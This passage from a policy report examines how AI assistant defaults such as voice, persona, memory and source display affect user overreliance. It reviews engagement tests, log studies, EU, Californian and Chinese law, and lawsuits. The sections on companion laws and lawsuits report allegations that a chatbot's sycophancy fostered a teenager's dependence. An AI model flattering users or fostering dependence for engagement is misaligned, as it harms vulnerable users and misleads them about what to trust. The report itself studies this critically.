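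AI companies have published engagement results from live tests. Nie and colleagues report that seven of eight new models for Meta's characters increased engagement, with gains of up to 8.8% in "breadth" and 19.4% in "depth". Breadth measures how regularly people use the characters. Depth measures how much people use the characters, counting only those who used them at all during the test, so it can rise just because occasional users left.

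In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), Meta researchers Li, Nath and colleagues describe a tool that predicts the results of tests on live users. They checked its predictions against 27 experiments on a live assistant. They trained part of the tool to predict whether a user would return within six hours, but warn that this target "is not user welfare", because someone may return after a bad answer as well as a good one. They withheld the identities of the models and experiments, so outsiders can't tell which changes raised engagement.

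No major AI company appears to have published a live A/B test showing how an interface default changed users' acceptance of right and wrong answers, though companies may have run such tests privately. OpenAI has described its GPT-4o test but not published the figures. It has also worked with the MIT Media Lab on users' emotional wellbeing, combining data from ChatGPT with a controlled study. Anthropic's test of approval prompts and Google DeepMind's memory trial come closer to measuring calibration, but both used recruited participants. A buyer can ask to see the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, since a rise in satisfaction or engagement is not a substitute for them.

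### What conversation logs reveal

Logs are the easiest evidence to collect on how users respond, and the analysis by Biswas and Lin shows how much we can learn from them. Biswas and Lin used a language model to sort users' next messages into three groups: accepting (carrying on without visible doubt), checking (asking for evidence or confirmation), and challenging (disputing the answer).

Users checked or challenged 28.7% of answers overall, but the rate varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, users questioned more than 70% of answers. These conversations were more common when users wanted technical help (14.0%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%). A default that attracts more technical questions could therefore raise the overall rate without making anyone more careful.

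Users also checked and challenged answers with a web address more often than those without one. Links may help people find mistakes, or people may get more links when they ask about disputed subjects. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart from an observational log, but they could with an A/B test that showed links to a random half of users.

A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the model's "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed. More importantly, the analysis counts users who check an answer elsewhere and then continue the conversation as accepting it. It also leaves out answers with no reply, including the last answer in every conversation, which may be the one the user acts on.

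Even users who visibly check an answer may trust it. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that researchers should not treat checking as simply the opposite of trust. An accountant may check every total from a calculator they trust completely, while someone else may doubt an answer but not check it because little depends on it.

Logs are much more useful once a team has graded the answers. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, and users question 30% of the wrong answers and 28% of the right ones. With a new default, they question 45% of the wrong answers and 29% of the right ones. The overall rate rises only from 28.1% to 29.8%, but users have become much better at choosing which answers to question. To learn about checks that happened outside the product, the team can ask a random sample of users what they did with a particular answer. It should ask a few days later, because asking at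 the time would remind them to check.

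## Judging defaults against company guidance and law

An outside reviewer can rarely run an A/B test or read a company's logs, but can compare a product's defaults with its maker's published guidance and with the law. Neither comparison shows whether users can tell right answers from wrong ones, so a reviewer will usually need some testing as well.

### What companies publish

Companies discuss overreliance in handbooks for designers, instructions for their models and contracts, but a customer can normally enforce only the contract.

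The handbooks are advisory. Google's People + AI Guidebook encourages designers to help users calibrate their trust, and to be open about a product's limits because people expect too much of products that seem human. Microsoft's Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction (2019) recommend making clear how well a system does its job. Apple's Human Interface Guidelines advise developers to express confidence figures in terms people already understand. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022) requires the company's own teams to help people who make decisions with certain systems stay aware of automation bias, but it gives customers no right to enforce this requirement.

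In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to express uncertainty where appropriate and to avoid sycophancy. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated, to avoid encouraging reliance that people wouldn't endorse on reflection, and never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. These documents mostly cover wording, so they offer little help in judging interface defaults such as a portrait or a hidden list of sources.

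The contracts can even leave users responsible for checking answers. OpenAI's terms tell users not to treat its output as their only source of facts. Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in September 2025, requires businesses that build on Claude to tell the public when a chatbot is an AI and to have a qualified professional review some kinds of high-risk advice. A railway that used Claude would owe these duties to Anthropic rather than to its passengers.

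None of these documents sets a maximum for how many wrong answers users may accept. Companies also revise them often, so a reviewer should keep a dated copy of the version that applied at the time.

### Article 14 and automation bias

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" uses, which include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design both the systems and their interfaces so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it, stop the system and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output.

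In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe the Act's provision on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt it will have much effect. It requires awareness of the bias but does not limit the bias itself. It also puts that duty on the provider, although the bias occurs in the organisation using the system, where workload and management can contribute to it. To prove that the bias affected a decision, a regulator would have to know the right decision, which in many cases nobody knows.

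Knowing about automation bias may solve only part of the problem. When Skitka explained the bias to students, they followed fewer wrong directives but missed just as many unannounced events. A recruiter who knows about the bias might therefore question a bad recommendation but still overlook a good applicant the software never recommended.

Article 14 has a tougher rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Skitka found no measurable benefit from a second crew member, though two people who check separately may do better than a crew working together.

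None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their start date as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A new voice or a collapsed source list may not count as significant.

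The technical standards are late too. Regulators will presume that a system complies with the Act's requirements if it follows the relevant official standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one standard, on quality management, as published. Laux and Ruschemeier want future standards to refer to current research on automation bias. That would give reviewers something more specific to check than "awareness".

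### The duty to disclose an AI

Article 50 affects far more products and has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people to let them know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the transparency duty is meant to prevent overreliance and help people calibrate their trust. The guidelines are not binding, but they show a reviewer how the Commission interprets the law.

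The Commission's factors for judging whether an AI is "obvious" include defaults such as a human-sounding voice, a human profile picture and advanced personalisation. A company that gives its assistant all three weakens its case for leaving out the notice. The exception for obvious AI covers only cases with almost no doubt. Companies can't use it for a service open to vulnerable members of the public who may find the AI less obvious, so a railway's public assistant, for example, would need a notice.

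The Commission also describes notices that are not enough by themselves:

- a sentence in the terms and conditions
- a generic label such as "assistant"
- a technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs"
- a general statement that a website's services use AI

The plain label "Assistant" may be a sensible alternative to a first name, but the product still has to disclose that it is an AI. A voice product should do this aloud at the start, because a distinctive tone is not enough.

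One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, including AI companions and health, legal or financial advice, but warns that people stop noticing repeated banners.

This duty protects people from mistaking a machine for a person. It probably does much less to help them calibrate their trust, because people in most overreliance experiments knew the advice came from an AI and still followed it when it was wrong. An AI label is also the same beside every answer, like the standing warnings that had little measured effect on trust.

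Other EU rules may matter more for a deceptive default. Consumer law prohibits misleading people about a service's main characteristics, and the AI Act has banned harmful AI manipulation and deception since February 2025. A company might breach the consumer rules by showing a progress message for a search that never took place, whether or not the product has an AI label.

### Companion chatbots in California and China

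Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, California's law on AI companions, in October 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), a few months after New York enacted its own. SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. As signed, it covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but excludes bots used only for customer service.

Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could think it was human. When they know a user is a minor, they must also, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

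China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and similarly cover AI that simulates a person to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists customer service, knowledge Q&A and work assistants among the excluded services.

Providers must make clear that users are not talking to a real person. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Users must be able to leave easily, for example with a button or a voice command, and the service must not keep talking to stop them from leaving. The rules also prohibit virtual partners and relatives for minors, and "excessively catering to users", which seems to include some sycophancy.

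Companies must assess a service's safety before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users. According to Latham & Watkins, the assessment must cover how long people use the service, their ages and how the provider handles emergencies, but the listed topics do not include how often users accept false answers. Where other laws set no penalty, fines for serious violations run from about $1,500 to $15,000, or up to about $30,000 when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. A large company could easily pay these fines, so an order to stop the service is the more serious threat.

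*AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) notes that China's internet regulator has also consulted on rules for "digital humans", or virtual avatars. Those rules could affect the choice of a face more directly.

| Rule | Products covered | Main interface duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | Let overseers override the system and stay aware of automation bias | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
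| EU, Article 50(1) | AI that interacts directly with people | Disclose the AI unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Disclose the AI where users could be misled; remind known minors every three hours | 1 January 2026 |
| China, interim measures | Continuing emotional interaction | Disclose the AI; remind dependent users every two hours; allow easy exit | 15 July 2026 |

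The Californian and Chinese rules leave out most products people use to look up facts. A railway assistant with a warm voice and a first name would probably fall outside both, even if passengers believed everything it told them. A general assistant is harder to classify, particularly once it has a persona and remembers personal conversations. In China, a company that adds a companionship feature to an existing service must assess that feature before launching it.

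### Lawsuits over design features

*我们还是理性人吗？* (辛, 沈 and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University report on how the US governs AI companions, cites two prominent cases, Garcia v. Character.AI and Raine v. OpenAI. In both, parents sued after a teenager's suicide and argued that the product's design was defective.

Megan Garcia's complaint, filed in Florida in 2024, alleged that Character.AI had made its characters seem human in ways that misled children. It criticised the app's realistic personas and voice calls. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in California in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT's persistent memory, human-like mannerisms and sycophancy had made their son dependent on it. OpenAI denies liability.

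In May 2025, the judge in the Garcia case allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The design claims could therefore proceed under product liability law, which lets people sue over defective designs. She did not decide whether any feature was defective, because a judge deciding whether a case can proceed assumes that the allegations are true. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no verdict on the features.

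Even a verdict for the parents would not establish that memory or a persona makes people accept more wrong answers, because the alleged harm is emotional dependence and the parents are challenging several features together. Google DeepMind's five-day memory trial with adults also does not show how a vulnerable teenager would respond after months of conversation. A reviewer can use the complaints as a list of features to examine, but not as proof of an effect.

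### Rules on features or on results

Lawmakers could regulate particular features, such as human portraits or missing AI labels, or they could limit the harm a product causes and let its maker choose the design.

Rules on features are much easier to enforce because an inspector can check a screenshot for a notice before anyone has been hurt. A small company can also follow such a rule without collecting the tens of thousands of answers that a live test may need.

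But a rule can easily restrict the wrong feature. In the experiments, first names and portraits had little effect, while presenting the AI as a trusted colleague seemed to make health workers accept more of its mistakes. A ban on portraits would still allow companies to present it that way. Features also have different effects when combined, and a company could replace a banned typing indicator with a chatty style that has a larger effect.

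Schimmelpfennig and colleagues raise another objection to universal restrictions, which is that countries differ. Their evidence on individual countries is weak, but it is a good reason not to assume that a ban tested in one country will help in another. The objection is weaker against disclosure, because people have an interest in knowing that they are talking to a machine, whether or not this changes their trust.

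Rules that regulate results address the harm directly, but their effect depends on what they measure. Suppose one assistant is wrong 1% of the time and users accept 80% of its wrong answers, while another is wrong 10% of the time and users accept 40%. If the law limited overreliance, measured as the share of wrong answers that users accept, to 50%, it would ban the first assistant and allow the second. Yet users would accept 8 wrong answers per 1,000 answers from the first and 40 from the second. A limit on the number of wrong answers accepted would avoid this problem, but the rule would also have to count right answers that users reject.

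Someone also has to choose the test questions and decide which answers are right. A company that picked easy questions would look safe, and questions about relationships often have no right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier's point about proving bias also applies here.

The best approach is probably to set fixed rules for honesty and to measure persuasion. An AI label and a truthful progress message are reasonable requirements in any product. For voices, personas, memory and source layouts, a law could require large companies to test their defaults and publish how often users accept right and wrong answers. The companies best able to pay would then bear the cost, and lawmakers would not have to guess in advance which portrait or voice is harmful.

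### A short review procedure

The reviewer should open a new account of the kind users will have and list its default settings before changing any of them. The list should cover voice, name, portrait, role, streaming, displayed reasoning, memory, sources, warnings and approval prompts. It should also include the date, country and model, since any of these can change what users see. At this stage the reviewer can check for legal problems, such as a missing AI notice.

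The reviewer should ask the company for the evidence behind each default. That evidence should show how often users accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, both with the default and with a realistic alternative. Satisfaction scores and return visits don't count, and neither does a study in which every answer was correct. For memory, the company should also show how often the answers were right with it on and off. Evidence from an older model may still be useful if the default affects only presentation, but the reviewer should ask why the result would apply to the current model.

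**The reviewer should test the defaults that lack evidence**, starting where a mistake would harm users most. A panel of volunteers who have agreed to see some false answers is usually enough to find a large effect. The reviewer needs about 170 wrong answers per version, each judged by a different person, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 55% in the share of wrong answers accepted. If each person judges four wrong answers, and people differ as much as the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, about 70 people per version would be enough. Each person should also see plenty of right answers.

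A test of this size would miss most effects of five points or less. If it finds no difference, the reviewer should report how large an effect it could have missed rather than call the default safe.
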